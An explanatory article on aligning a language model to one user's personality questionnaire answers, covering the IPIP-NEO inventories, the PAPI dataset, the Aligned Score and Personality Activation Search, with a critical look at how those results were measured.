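# Aligning an AI Assistant's Personality to an Individual User's Trait Profile

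## What it means to match an assistant to a user's personality

Personality alignment customises an AI assistant to an individual user. The user fills in a personality questionnaire, and developers adjust a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so that it answers, speaks or chooses as that user would. The questionnaires come from personality psychology, and the adjustment methods come from machine learning.

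Suppose a user named Ruth spends fifteen minutes rating 120 short statements about herself. A program uses her ratings to score her as high on anxiety, fairly high on orderliness and low on sociability. It also uses them to adjust her assistant, so her version differs from her neighbour's. Whether her version is better for her depends on the aim of the adjustment, and researchers have meant several different things by matching an assistant to a user's personality.

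### From answers to a trait profile

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five, five broad traits that everyone has to some degree. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) describes openness as curiosity and creativity, conscientiousness as organisation and diligence, extraversion as sociability and energy, agreeableness as cooperation and warmth, and neuroticism as anxiety and distress. Low neuroticism is called emotional stability. The Dark Triad is a separate group of antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Researchers mostly study these traits in ordinary people, at levels below a clinical disorder.

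A standard questionnaire for such traits is called an inventory, and each statement in it is an item. Work on language models repeatedly uses the IPIP-NEO-120, which Johnson (2014) shortened from a 300-item version in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*. It has 24 items for each of the Big Five traits, four for each of the trait's six narrower facets. The items are short phrases such as "Worry about things", "Love large parties" and "Leave a mess in my room", and the respondent rates each one on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

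The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), which supplies the items, assigns 1 to "Very Inaccurate" and 5 to "Very Accurate" when agreement points toward the trait. When agreement points away from the trait, the item is reverse-scored, so "Very Inaccurate" becomes 5 and "Very Accurate" becomes 1. Suppose Ruth marks "Panic easily" as very accurate (5), "Become overwhelmed by events" as moderately accurate (4) and "Feel that I'm unable to deal with things" as neither (3). She marks "Remain calm under pressure" as moderately inaccurate, which is reverse-scored as 4. Her total for vulnerability, a facet of neuroticism, is 16 on a range from 4 to 20. Adding up all 24 neuroticism items the same way gives a score between 24 and 120, and her five trait scores form her trait profile. To tell whether a score is high, psychologists compare it with the scores of a reference group, a step that *Large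 language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists among the basic principles of the field.

Reverse-scored items only partly prevent a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a trait, because Johnson did not balance them with forward-scored items. Someone who marked every statement "Very Accurate" would score 92 out of 120 for neuroticism and 52 for agreeableness. Johnson thought such response habits mattered little in people, but that may not be true of a language model filling in the same form.

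A profile also loses information. A person who gives the middle answer to all 24 items of a trait scores 72, and so does a person whose answers are all extreme and cancel out. A model could therefore match Ruth's profile and still get many of her individual answers wrong. Some items are hardly about temperament. The openness scale includes "Tend to vote for liberal political candidates", so a model that reproduces a person's answers also reproduces some of that person's politics.

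The five trait scales are internally consistent, with Cronbach's alphas between 0.81 and 0.90. Alpha measures how closely a scale's items correlate with one another, and its maximum is 1. The scores agree less closely with other people's ratings. In a sample of 160 people, Johnson found an average correlation of 0.37 between the short trait scales and ratings by acquaintances, with 0.49 for neuroticism and only 0.25 for agreeableness. He considered the facet scales good enough for research but advised against using them for important decisions about individuals. Ruth's profile records how she describes herself, and people who know her might describe her somewhat differently.

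### What developers change in a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ye and colleagues write this as a function, which in simplified form is

P(next token | context) = *f*(context; θ)

where the context is everything in the conversation so far and θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to give replies that people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, hired annotators compare pairs of replies and the developers train the model toward the kind that annotators prefer.

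Training pools the comparisons made by many people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the result suits an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct, and the minority gets a worse assistant. This supports adapting to individuals, but it does not show that a personality test is the right guide for doing so.

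Methods differ in which part of the function they change. Prompting changes only the context. A developer can write a description of Ruth into the model's input, or include some of her questionnaire answers as examples (few-shot prompting). This takes few resources and is easy to undo. Gârbacea objects that prompts steer surface behaviour well but do not easily reshape how the model reasons, and that developers must condense a long user history to fit it in the context, which loses information.

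Fine-tuning changes θ. The developer trains the model further on a small set of examples, either altering all its weights or adding a small set of new ones and leaving the rest alone. Preference optimisation is a kind of fine-tuning that learns from comparisons, and the literature on personality alignment uses two versions of it:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs a separate reward model, which learns from the comparisons to score replies. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm moves the weights in small steps toward replies that score higher.
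- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It adjusts the weights so that the preferred reply in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Either method can use one person's choices instead of many people's. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists practical problems with training on individuals: the methods need a lot of data from each user, may overfit to quirks when data is limited, and require much more computation than prompting.

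Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on as the model processes text, and leaves the context and weights unchanged. A developer looks for a direction in those numbers that separates, for example, agreeing with a statement from disagreeing with it, and adds a vector along that direction each time the model runs. An activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. One user's adjustment is a small file of vectors, which the developer can switch on for Ruth and off for the next person.

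### Three aims under one name

A developer using any of these methods still has to decide what the adjusted model should get right. The aim could be to respond to questionnaire items and decisions as Ruth would, to speak in a manner like hers, or to predict which replies she will prefer. A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Suppose Ruth is booking a trip and asks whether 50 minutes is enough to change planes, with both flights on one ticket. A model that reproduces Ruth's answers would reply that it's too tight and she should take the later flight, which only repeats the worry that made her ask. A model that copies only her manner could give any verdict, in short, hedged, slightly apologetic sentences like hers. Predicting what she wants is harder. She may want a steady voice and a few facts, such as how far apart the gates are and what the airline will do if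 she misses the second flight. Or she may want a list of everything that could go wrong, so that she can plan for it. Two equally anxious people could differ on this, and a neuroticism score may not distinguish them.

The odds of making the connection are the same whoever asks. If they are poor, a very calm traveller needs the warning at least as much as Ruth does, but an assistant that faithfully copied that traveller's personality would dismiss the risk.

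The word "anxious" can also describe either a trait or a state. Ye and colleagues distinguish traits, which endure, from states, which pass. Neuroticism is a trait, but worrying about a boarding pass is a state that people who score low on neuroticism also experience. Gârbacea similarly notes that one user may want different replies when casually exploring a subject and when making a critical decision. The questionnaire is filled in only once, so it doesn't record which situation the user is in today.

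Work on each aim uses different evidence. For reproducing answers, the natural test is to withhold some of a person's questionnaire answers and compare the model's answers with them. Work on manner uses the person's language. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (2025) proposes profiles of an individual's vocabulary that a spoken agent could use, and trait scores are not an obvious part of them. To learn what a person wants, researchers look at their choices. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) describes a method that infers a written description of a user from their past choices between pairs of replies, then gives that description and the most informative choices to a reward model, which predicts future choices. Each user has made only a few choices, and any single choice is an uncertain sign of the underlying preference, but the data do concern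 what the person wants from an assistant.

An earlier survey, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), separates role-playing, where the model takes on a persona such as a ship's captain, from personalisation, where the model caters to the user's persona, for example by remembering a nut allergy. Personality alignment mixes the two by having the model play the user's persona. This might be a good way to cater to the user, but that needs evidence.

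In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, the paper that gave the approach its name, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025) define the goal as both matching a person's "unique preferences and priorities" and "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making". To motivate the work, they note that some customers value politeness and others efficiency. This is a difference in what people want from a service, and it could exist between people with identical trait profiles. To explain why mirroring should help, they suggest that a conservative person may prefer more cautious advice. This connects mirroring a person's traits to meeting their preferences, but the connection is an empirical claim that is plausible for some traits and less so for others, since disorganised people, for example, probably don't want disorganised answers.

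The term "personality alignment" also causes confusion because studies use it for different measures. Zhu and colleagues measure it by the gap between a model's answers to questionnaire items and a person's. Rahman and Desai use it for the distance between a user's five trait scores and those of an agent whose traits they set by prompt, without trying to reproduce the user's answers. "Personality matching" is a convenient name for the broader practice of giving an assistant trait levels close to its user's, by any method.

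### Where the idea came from

The idea that people would like a machine that resembles them is older than language models. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) at Stanford had computers present the same information in either a dominant style, with assertions and commands, or a submissive one, with questions and suggestions. Dominant people preferred the dominant computer, and submissive people preferred the submissive one. Moon and Nass (1996) reported in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change* that people liked a computer best when it started out unlike them and became similar. These experiments tested only the computers' manner of communicating, and the computers followed scripts.

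*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) fitted language models to preferences that users stated themselves, without a personality test. Users chose whether replies should be pitched at a schoolchild or a specialist, brief or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly, which makes eight combinations. Training a model for every combination becomes impractical as the options multiply, so the researchers trained one model per preference and then averaged the weights of the models that matched a user's choices. GPT-4 annotated the training data, standing in for people with each preference, though the researchers also checked the results with 24 human crowdworkers. Jang and colleagues presented stated preferences as an advantage because users keep control of the output and of how much personal data they reveal.

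Zhu and colleagues brought the psychological inventory into this line of work, partly for a practical reason. They estimated that aligning a model such as Llama 2 takes around three million sentences, which nobody will collect from one person, whereas a person can finish a 120-item inventory in 10 to 20 minutes. The first version of their paper, *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, appeared in August 2024 with a dataset of Big Five questionnaires called PAPI. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 also covered the Dark Triad. The paper introduced Personality Activation Search, an activation-steering method that fits a model to one person's answers.

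ChatGPT lets users pick its personality from a menu, which OpenAI lists as Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Separate settings, explained in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, let them turn qualities such as warmth up or down. OpenAI says the choice of personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. In the company's sample replies to someone worried about a message that has gone unanswered for an hour, the Efficient and Friendly versions both treat the silence as ordinary but differ in tone. Users don't need to fill in a questionnaire, and they can choose any personality, whatever their own character.

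## The PAPI dataset: completed questionnaires as an alignment target

A developer who wants a model to answer as a particular person would needs something to compare the model's answers with. Zhu and colleagues built the PAPI (Personality Alignment with Personality Inventories) dataset for this purpose. It contains completed questionnaires from 325,505 people.

### Who filled in the questionnaires

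PAPI combines a group of 307,313 people who answered Big Five items with a group of 18,192 who answered the Short Dark Triad, which has nine items for each of its three traits. Nothing links the two groups, so no one in PAPI has scores on all eight traits. Zhu and colleagues rank methods by the sum of eight trait errors, so they are adding errors on different people.

The Big Five respondents were unpaid volunteers who took the test online. About 60% were female. Their average age was 25, the youngest were 10, and more than three quarters were under about 30. They came from many countries, but 69% were from the United States. Including Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia raises the share to 85%.

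These appear to be the same people Johnson described in 2014 when he tested his short inventory, since his sample has exactly the same numbers of men and women. Zhu and colleagues date the questionnaires to between 1998 and 2019, but the end date can't be right if Johnson already had them all in 2014. Kajonius and Johnson put the answers in a public archive in 2019, as *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"*.

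Johnson's account also differs from PAPI's on how people answered. Zhu and colleagues say the subjects completed both the IPIP-NEO-120 and the longer IPIP-NEO-300. According to Johnson, this group completed only the 300-item form, and he scored the 120-item version from the same answers. (Another 619,150 people took only the short form, and their data is in a separate file in the archive.) Each person's two sets of answers in PAPI therefore come from one sitting, with the same mood and the same understanding of the questions.

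Johnson started with 334,161 completed forms and removed about 8% because they were duplicates, had too many gaps, or looked inattentive or inconsistent. This filtering is sensible for personality research, but it leaves people whose answers are easier to predict from their other answers than those of a user who rushes through the form.

Zhu and colleagues write that the Dark Triad answers went through the same pipeline and quality controls, but they credit a different website, OpenPsychometrics. Kaggle hosts a public copy of 18,192 surveys from that site, titled *Short Dark Triad Responses*, which its uploader describes as raw data. Psychologists used to measure the three traits with three separate tests in different formats. Delroy Paulhus and Daniel Jones developed the Short Dark Triad in 2011 to replace them with one short test.

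### The prediction task

Zhu and colleagues set aside 300 Big Five respondents and 300 Dark Triad respondents as test subjects and released everyone else's answers for developing new methods. For each Big Five test subject, the developer adjusts a model using the person's answers to the IPIP-NEO-120 and then has it predict their answers to the IPIP-NEO-300, which covers the same 30 facets with ten items each instead of four. For each Dark Triad test subject, the developer uses 18 answers, six per trait, and the model predicts the remaining nine.

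The researchers give the model each item in a fixed template, which presents the statement as a description of "you" and lists the five answer options. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so it gives the same answer each time. In their illustration, a respondent picks "Very Accurate" for a statement and an unadjusted assistant picks "Moderately Inaccurate". If agreeing with the statement indicates more of the trait, those answers score 5 and 2, so the assistant is off by 3.

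### How the Aligned Score works

The Aligned Score averages these gaps. For a trait *d*, it is

Aligned Score = (1/*M*) Σᵢ [ (1/*N*) Σₖ | *f*(model's answer to item *k*) − *f*(person *i*'s answer to item *k*) | ]

where *M* is the number of test subjects, *N* is the number of test items for that trait, and *f* turns an answer into a number from 1 to 5. One takes the size of the gap on each item, ignoring its direction, averages over the items for one person, and then averages over people. A score of 0 means identical answers. The maximum is 4, for a model that picks the opposite extreme every time. Reverse-scoring makes no difference, because it replaces each answer *a* with 6 − *a*, and the gap between two answers stays the same.

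Suppose a person's answers to four items of one trait, after any reverse-scoring, are 5, 4, 2 and 1. Here are three models that try to match them:

| | Answers | Trait average | Gaps | Aligned Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3.0 | | |
| Model A | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.5 | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Model C | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 4, 2, 2, 4 | 3.0 |

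Models B and C both match the person's trait average exactly, yet both score worse than Model A, which doesn't. Model C gets every item backwards. For any one person, the gap between the two trait averages can't exceed the Aligned Score, so a low score guarantees a similar trait average, but the reverse isn't true. This makes the Aligned Score a stricter test than comparing two trait profiles. Zhu and colleagues give a reason for wanting a stricter test: people with similar Big Five profiles may still prefer different behaviours.

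An average score doesn't show how errors are distributed across items. A model could score 1.0 by being one step off on every item, or by being right on three items out of four and reversing the person's view on the fourth. The second model might be worse to use, depending on the item.

OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 20% of the queries, especially those touching on self-awareness or consciousness, and the researchers left these out of its score. They made Meta's Llama 3 models answer by starting each reply with the word "Option". GPT-4o's scores therefore cover a somewhat different set of questions from Llama 3's, which complicates comparisons between them.

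### Items that appear on both forms

The 300-item form contains all 120 items of the short form, and Johnson published each item's number on the two forms. "Worry about things", for example, is item 1 on both. In the first version of *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues call the long form a superset of the short one and define the test answers as the answers to the long form. If that definition is taken literally, the developer already has the person's answers to 40% of the test.

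According to the appendix to the ICLR version, the researchers removed the items shared with the IPIP-NEO-120 from one test, in which models write short passages about the statements. They describe no such step for the main test, so its scores may cover all 300 items or only the 180 new ones.

The difference could be large. If the shared items are included, then

overall score = 0.4 × (error on shared items) + 0.6 × (error on new items)

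A model that copied the 120 known answers perfectly and was off by 1.5 on everything else would score 0.9. Few-shot prompting makes copying possible, because the person's answers are in the model's input. Personality Activation Search (PAS) condenses the answers into a set of vectors, so the model can't look them up. Any overlap would therefore tend to inflate the scores of the prompting methods that PAS is compared with.

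The published scores give some hints about whether models copied answers from the prompt. With a person's answers in its prompt, the smaller Llama 3 model scored 1.40 on extraversion. If it had copied all the shared answers, its error on the new items would have been 2.33. That is worse than answering "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" every time, which is never off by more than 2. So either the model copied poorly or the test left out the shared items. GPT-4o scored between 0.80 and 1.02 on the Big Five traits with the same kind of prompt. It did about as well on the Dark Triad (0.76 to 0.83), where no items are shared. Copying is therefore probably not the main reason for its Big Five results, although the Dark Triad items may be easier to guess.

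Removing the 120 shared items would still leave some near-copies. When Johnson shortened the inventory, he dropped items worded too much like others. He kept "Dislike changes", for example, but replaced "Don't like the idea of change" with a less repetitive item. The dropped item is still on the long form, so a model given Ruth's answer to "Dislike changes" can predict her answer to it without learning anything about her personality. A harder test would hold out whole facets. For instance, the developer could adjust the model without any orderliness items and see whether it predicts how tidy Ruth says she is.

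### What would count as a good score

An Aligned Score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score with no information about the person. For the person in the table above, choosing at random would give an average score of 1.7 and always choosing the middle option gives 1.5, both of which are easy to beat.

A better comparison is the population's typical answer to each item. Suppose that out of 100 people rating "Love to help others", 40 answer 5, 40 answer 4, 12 answer 3, 5 answer 2 and 3 answer 1. These numbers are invented, but most people like to think of themselves as helpful. A model that answers 4 for everybody would be off by 0.71 on average, with no personalisation. The average error would be higher for items that split people more evenly.

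Zhu and colleagues compare PAS with other ways of adjusting a model, but not with this impersonal guess. The best Big Five result in their main comparison is 0.72, for openness, and most of the good ones are between 0.8 and 1.0. Some of this accuracy could come from knowing how people in general answer. Testing this would take little work, because Kajonius and Johnson have made the individual answers public and the best single guess for each item is the median answer.

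Johnson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much knowing someone's traits could improve on that guess. The 24 neuroticism items have an alpha of 0.90. Alpha depends on the number of items *n* and their average correlation *r*:

α = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 24 items, an alpha of 0.90 implies an average correlation (*r*) of about 0.27 between items. If a new neuroticism item correlates with the others to the same degree, its correlation with a person's total score is √(α*r*), or about 0.50. The total would then explain a quarter of the variation in answers to the new item, and using it to predict those answers would reduce the typical error by about 13%. For the four-item facet scales, which have an average alpha of 0.75, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 18%.

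So if the impersonal guess were off by 0.90 on average, knowing Ruth's neuroticism score would reduce the error to about 0.78, and knowing the relevant facet score would reduce it to about 0.74. This calculation treats all the items in a scale as interchangeable, which they aren't, and a language model that uses the items' meanings might do better. Still, it suggests that a model that uses Ruth's trait profile well may beat one without any information about her by only one or two tenths of a point, which is also the size of the difference between many of the methods in the paper.

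A score of zero is the wrong target, because Ruth wouldn't score zero against herself. If she retook the test next month and moved one step on half the items, her second set of answers would score 0.5 against her first. A model that scored 0.5 would then be as close to her original answers as she is, and one that scored much lower would be reproducing chance variation from the day she first took the test. PAPI's Big Five respondents appear to have answered in a single sitting, so we can't use the dataset to find this limit. That would require some people to take the test twice.

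### How the researchers chose the test subjects

Several of the methods train or adjust a separate model for each person, which is impractical for 300,000 people. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose their test subjects by k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups. The algorithm starts with a set number of centres, here 300. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. The researchers then picked the person closest to each centre. They ran this procedure separately for the Big Five and Dark Triad groups.

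The method spreads the test subjects across many kinds of people, including some that a small random sample might miss. The mean trait scores of the 300 Big Five subjects are also within 0.03 points of the full group's, although 68% of these subjects are female, compared with 60% overall.

The drawback is that the test subjects are the most typical members of their clusters. The procedure passes over people at the edges, who are more likely to have unusual combinations of answers, such as loving large parties but avoiding crowds. These people are presumably harder to predict, and an average assistant fits them worst. Each cluster also supplies one test subject whether it has 200 members or 2,000, so the average score over test subjects does not estimate the average score over users.

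One set of results in the appendix is consistent with the test subjects being unusually easy. When Zhu and colleagues broke down PAS's errors by gender, the error on agreeableness was 1.33 for men and 1.53 for women, but in the main test it was 0.94 for the smaller Llama 3 model and 0.98 for the larger. The other four traits show the same pattern. An average over men and women must fall between the two groups' averages, so the breakdown must use different people or a different set-up. Different people are the more likely explanation, because the researchers introduce the breakdown by describing the people outside the test set. Running the main test on a few hundred randomly chosen respondents would show whether the original test subjects were unusually easy.

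### Self-descriptions as a target

A perfect score would only mean that a model describes Ruth as she describes herself. How closely people's self-descriptions match what others see depends heavily on the trait. Among the 160 people whose acquaintances rated them, Johnson found a correlation of 0.52 between the four orderliness items and the acquaintances' ratings of orderliness. For the morality facet, which has items such as "Cheat to get ahead" and "Take advantage of others", the correlation was only 0.09. The acquaintances may be wrong, since people who cheat usually hide it. Johnson suggests that people and their acquaintances differ in their motives and in what they know. Whoever is right, a developer who aligns a model to the morality answers is using self-descriptions that agree very little with acquaintances' ratings.

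The model's answers are also self-descriptions, and they may be less informative than a person's. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the IPIP-NEO-300 answers of 56 language models, with 20,993 of Johnson's respondents as the human reference. The study compared models with a human population and did not fit any model to an individual, so its result applies only indirectly to PAPI. It is still a reason to doubt that a model that rates itself as orderly will behave that way.

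Zhu and colleagues partly checked this with the passage-writing test. The model gets a statement from the inventory and describes a situation where the statement would apply and what it would do, think and feel. GPT-4o then grades the passage from 1 to 6 for how well it fits the person's rating of the statement. In one example, the person had answered "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" to "Would never cheat on my taxes". The model wrote about being tempted to change some figures, remembering a friend's audit, and deciding to file an honest return. GPT-4o gave this a 2 because the ending was too firmly honest for someone who had chosen the middle option.

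This tests more than multiple choice does, but it still uses the person's rating as the standard. The middle option is also hard to turn into a story. Someone who chose it might cheat a little, might never have thought about cheating, or might have been unsure what to answer, and the right passage would be different in each case.

Matching a user's rating is also different from helping them, as with Ruth's flight connection. Someone who asks for help with a tax return needs correct figures and a warning about anything illegal, whatever they answered to the tax item. If Ruth marks "Have difficulty starting tasks" as very accurate, PAPI doesn't record whether she wants an assistant that breaks the job into small steps, nags her, or leaves her alone until the deadline. To find out, researchers would need both people's inventories and their reactions to an assistant's real replies.

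## Steering a model toward one person's answers

Once a developer has Ruth's questionnaire answers, they need to make a model give the same ones. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* presents a method for this, Personality Activation Search (PAS), and compares it with six other ways of adjusting a model. PAS is a form of activation steering, so it changes neither the prompt nor the weights.

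### How PAS works

A model such as Llama 3 is a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads. A head gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a short list of numbers. Llama-3-8B, the smaller of the two Llama models in the study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. PAS searches for the few heads whose outputs are most closely related to how a particular person answers.

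Zhu and colleagues start by turning the person's items into yes-or-no questions. Each prompt contains a statement describing "you", followed by "Do you agree?", and ends with "Yes" or "No". The researchers run the model on these prompts and record every head's activations. They call the "Yes" prompts positive examples and the "No" prompts negative examples, but they don't explain how they use the person's own ratings. If "Yes" were positive for every statement, everybody would get the same examples, so presumably the labels swap when the person disagreed with the statement.

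This step discards how strongly a person answered. Ruth rated "Panic easily" as very accurate and "Become overwhelmed by events" as moderately accurate, and both answers become "Yes". Her middle answer to "Feel that I'm unable to deal with things" fits neither label.

The researchers then train a linear probe for each head. A probe is a simple classifier, and this one tries to tell positive examples from negative ones using only that head's numbers:

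p = sigmoid(⟨θ, x⟩)

Here x is the list of the head's activations on one prompt, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns this sum, z, into p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the example is positive. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

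Zhu and colleagues train the probes on 60% of the examples, check them on the other 40%, and keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. The total error across the Big Five traits was lowest with 24 heads, at 4.41, compared with 4.53 for 6 heads and 4.82 for 48. The main comparison uses the same scores for 24 heads, so they seem to have chosen K on the test subjects themselves. This matters little, because anything from 6 to 24 heads gives nearly the same result.

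The most accurate of a thousand probes may have scored well partly by chance. If each of Ruth's 120 items supplies one "Yes" and one "No" example, there are 144 examples for training and 96 for checking. A useless probe would get about half of the 96 right, but the luckiest of 1,024 independent useless probes would get about 66% right. An accurate probe shows only that a head's activations carry information about the answer, and changing those activations might not change the answer.

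When the adjusted model runs, PAS adds a vector to the output of each selected head. The vector points in the direction of θ, because moving x that way raises p fastest. For the attention part of one layer, the calculation is

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ [ Attₕ(Pₕ x) + α σₕ ]

where

- x is the list of activations entering the layer, and x′ is the list after the attention heads have added their outputs;
- Σₕ adds up the contributions of all the heads in the layer;
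- Pₕ converts x into the smaller set of numbers that head *h* works with, and Qₕ converts the head's output back to full size;
- Attₕ is the head's ordinary attention calculation;
- σₕ is the vector along the probe's direction, and it is zero for heads outside the selected K;
- α is the strength of the adjustment.

Zhu and colleagues call σₕ a standard vector, presumably because its length reflects how much the activations usually vary in that direction.

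The last step is to choose α. The program searches between 0 and 10 for the value that gives the smallest average distance between the steered model's answers and the person's known answers. It narrows the range at each step, for example by comparing 4 with 6 and discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one. This works if the distance falls to a single lowest point and then rises. If the distance dips more than once, the search could settle on the wrong value. This is possible because a model's multiple-choice answers change in jumps as α increases.

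Zhu and colleagues describe PAS as finding the right distance for several traits at once, but their equations contain only one steering strength, α. A single α can't make Ruth's assistant much more anxious and only slightly more orderly unless the directions already contain that balance.

They illustrate α with a user high in conscientiousness and low in extraversion who asks how to prepare for a job interview. At α = 0 the model gives a few lines of standard advice, including practising with a friend. At α = 4, which they call optimal, it gives a nine-point plan and suggests rehearsing alone first. At α = 7 the plan has twelve points and covers a trial run of the journey and a notepad with two pens. The longer plans may well suit this user's habits. But a disorganised user may need a checklist more, and a shy one might gain most from practising with another person.

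### The methods PAS competed with

Few-shot prompting is the simplest alternative. The developer puts the person's questionnaire statements and ratings into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The model gets every answer, including middle ratings and the difference between "moderately" and "very". It then has to infer how the person would rate a new statement.

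The Personality Prompt, or P², replaces the list of answers with a description of the person. Zhu and colleagues gave each person's answers to Llama-3-70B and asked it for a natural portrait that avoided the words "accurate" and "inaccurate". The portrait conveys the ratings less precisely. In their example, the person gave the middle answer to "Worry about things", but the portrait describes someone who tends to worry. A "Moderately Accurate" for "Make friends easily" became "a social butterfly".

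For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the researchers trained a separate set of added weights for each test subject. They could calculate the reward directly, so they didn't need a reward model. The reward was the negative of the distance between the model's answer and the person's, or −6 if the reply contained no recognisable answer. PPO therefore optimised almost exactly the quantity that the final test measures.

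Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also used a separate set of added weights for each person. It needs pairs of better and worse replies, so the researchers paired each answer with its opposite, such as "Very Accurate" with "Very Inaccurate". Middle answers have no opposite, so the researchers dropped them, and training never rewarded a model for choosing "Neither". Each model trained for 250 steps on batches of 16. With at most 120 items available, it trained on each one at least 33 times on average, which makes overfitting likely.

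Prompt-MORL (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning) comes from Jang and colleagues' work on stated preferences. It trains one model for everyone, using a reward model that scores replies on each personality trait. A line in the prompt then gives the user's trait scores as the AI's level for each trait.

Personalized Soups comes from the same work. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the developer trains a high and a low model for each Big Five trait and a high, a medium and a low model for each Dark Triad trait, 19 in all. A user's scores then determine how much each model contributes to a weighted average of the models' parameters. Like Prompt-MORL, this method uses only a person's trait scores, not the individual answers behind them, so two people with the same profile get the same model.

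### Results on the questionnaire

The table shows the Aligned Scores, the average distances between a model's answers and a person's, where lower is better. Each cell gives the sum for the Big Five traits, then the sum for the Dark Triad traits, then the total.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 + 4.48 = 8.89 | 4.74 + 4.47 = 9.21 | |
| Personalized Soups | 4.98 + 4.68 = 9.66 | 5.21 + 4.83 = 10.04 | |
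| Prompt-MORL | 5.35 + 5.34 = 10.69 | 5.77 + 4.90 = 10.67 | |
| Few-shot prompting | 5.96 + 5.19 = 11.15 | 5.21 + 4.73 = 9.94 | 4.42 + 2.39 = 6.81 |
| P² | 7.03 + 5.22 = 12.25 | 7.12 + 5.06 = 12.18 | 7.71 + 5.21 = 12.92 |
| DPO | 7.45 + 5.52 = 12.97 | 7.21 + 5.09 = 12.30 | |
| PPO | 7.62 + 5.65 = 13.27 | 7.54 + 5.38 = 12.92 | |

(For Prompt-MORL on Llama-3-8B, Zhu and colleagues print a total of 10.88, but their eight trait scores add up to 10.69.)

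PAS has the lowest total on both Llama models. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues also write that PAS on Llama-3-8B outperforms GPT-4o, but this is true only of GPT-4o with the P² portrait. With few-shot prompting, GPT-4o totals 6.81, well below PAS's 8.89. The two are nearly equal on the Big Five, at 4.42 and 4.41. GPT-4o is closer to people's answers on conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, and PAS is closer on agreeableness and openness. GPT-4o's whole lead comes from the Dark Triad, as the researchers acknowledge in their discussion of the results. The claim in the introduction may be left over from the first version of the paper, which covered only the Big Five.

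Even the tie on the Big Five is approximate, because GPT-4o sometimes refused to answer and the two questionnaires may overlap. Still, a small open model with PAS comes close to a much more capable model on these five traits.

The advantage of PAS over few-shot prompting shrinks as models improve. On the Big Five, it is 0.31 points per trait with Llama-3-8B and 0.09 with Llama-3-70B. GPT-4o closes the gap without any steering. All three models date from 2024, and today's much stronger models probably use 120 answers in a prompt at least as well. PAS also needs access to a model's activations, so only the company that runs a closed model like GPT-4o could apply PAS to it.

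Zhu and colleagues suggest that PAS did worse on the larger Llama model because large models' broad training makes them harder to adapt to one person. The evidence for this is thin. Most of the difference comes from openness, where the error rose from 0.72 to 0.99, and PAS did slightly better on the Dark Triad. Five of the six competing methods also had at least slightly better totals with the larger model. The researchers also ran the 70B model at reduced numerical precision, which might affect a method that depends on small changes to activations.

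Results on the Dark Triad differ by trait. Most methods do about as well on Machiavellianism as on the Big Five. On narcissism and psychopathy, every method on the Llama models has an error of at least 1.6, and several are above 2, which is worse than always choosing the middle option. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of such traits for smaller models. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had errors of 2.04 and 2.00 on the same two traits with the P² portrait, and 0.76 and 0.83 when it saw the actual answers. For PAS, a shortage of data may contribute, since 18 answers leave only about 14 examples for checking the probes. Even if all 1,024 probes were useless, nearly 30 would get at least 11 of the 14 right by chance, enough to fill all 24 places.

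PPO came last although its reward was almost the same as the test measure, which suggests that the model learned very little in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the person's answers did much better. In a separate comparison on the Big Five with Llama-3-8B, full fine-tuning totalled 4.89, and three variants that need less computation totalled between 4.94 and 5.15. PAS totalled 4.41, about 10% better than the best fine-tuned model, but this lead is much smaller than its lead over PPO and DPO.

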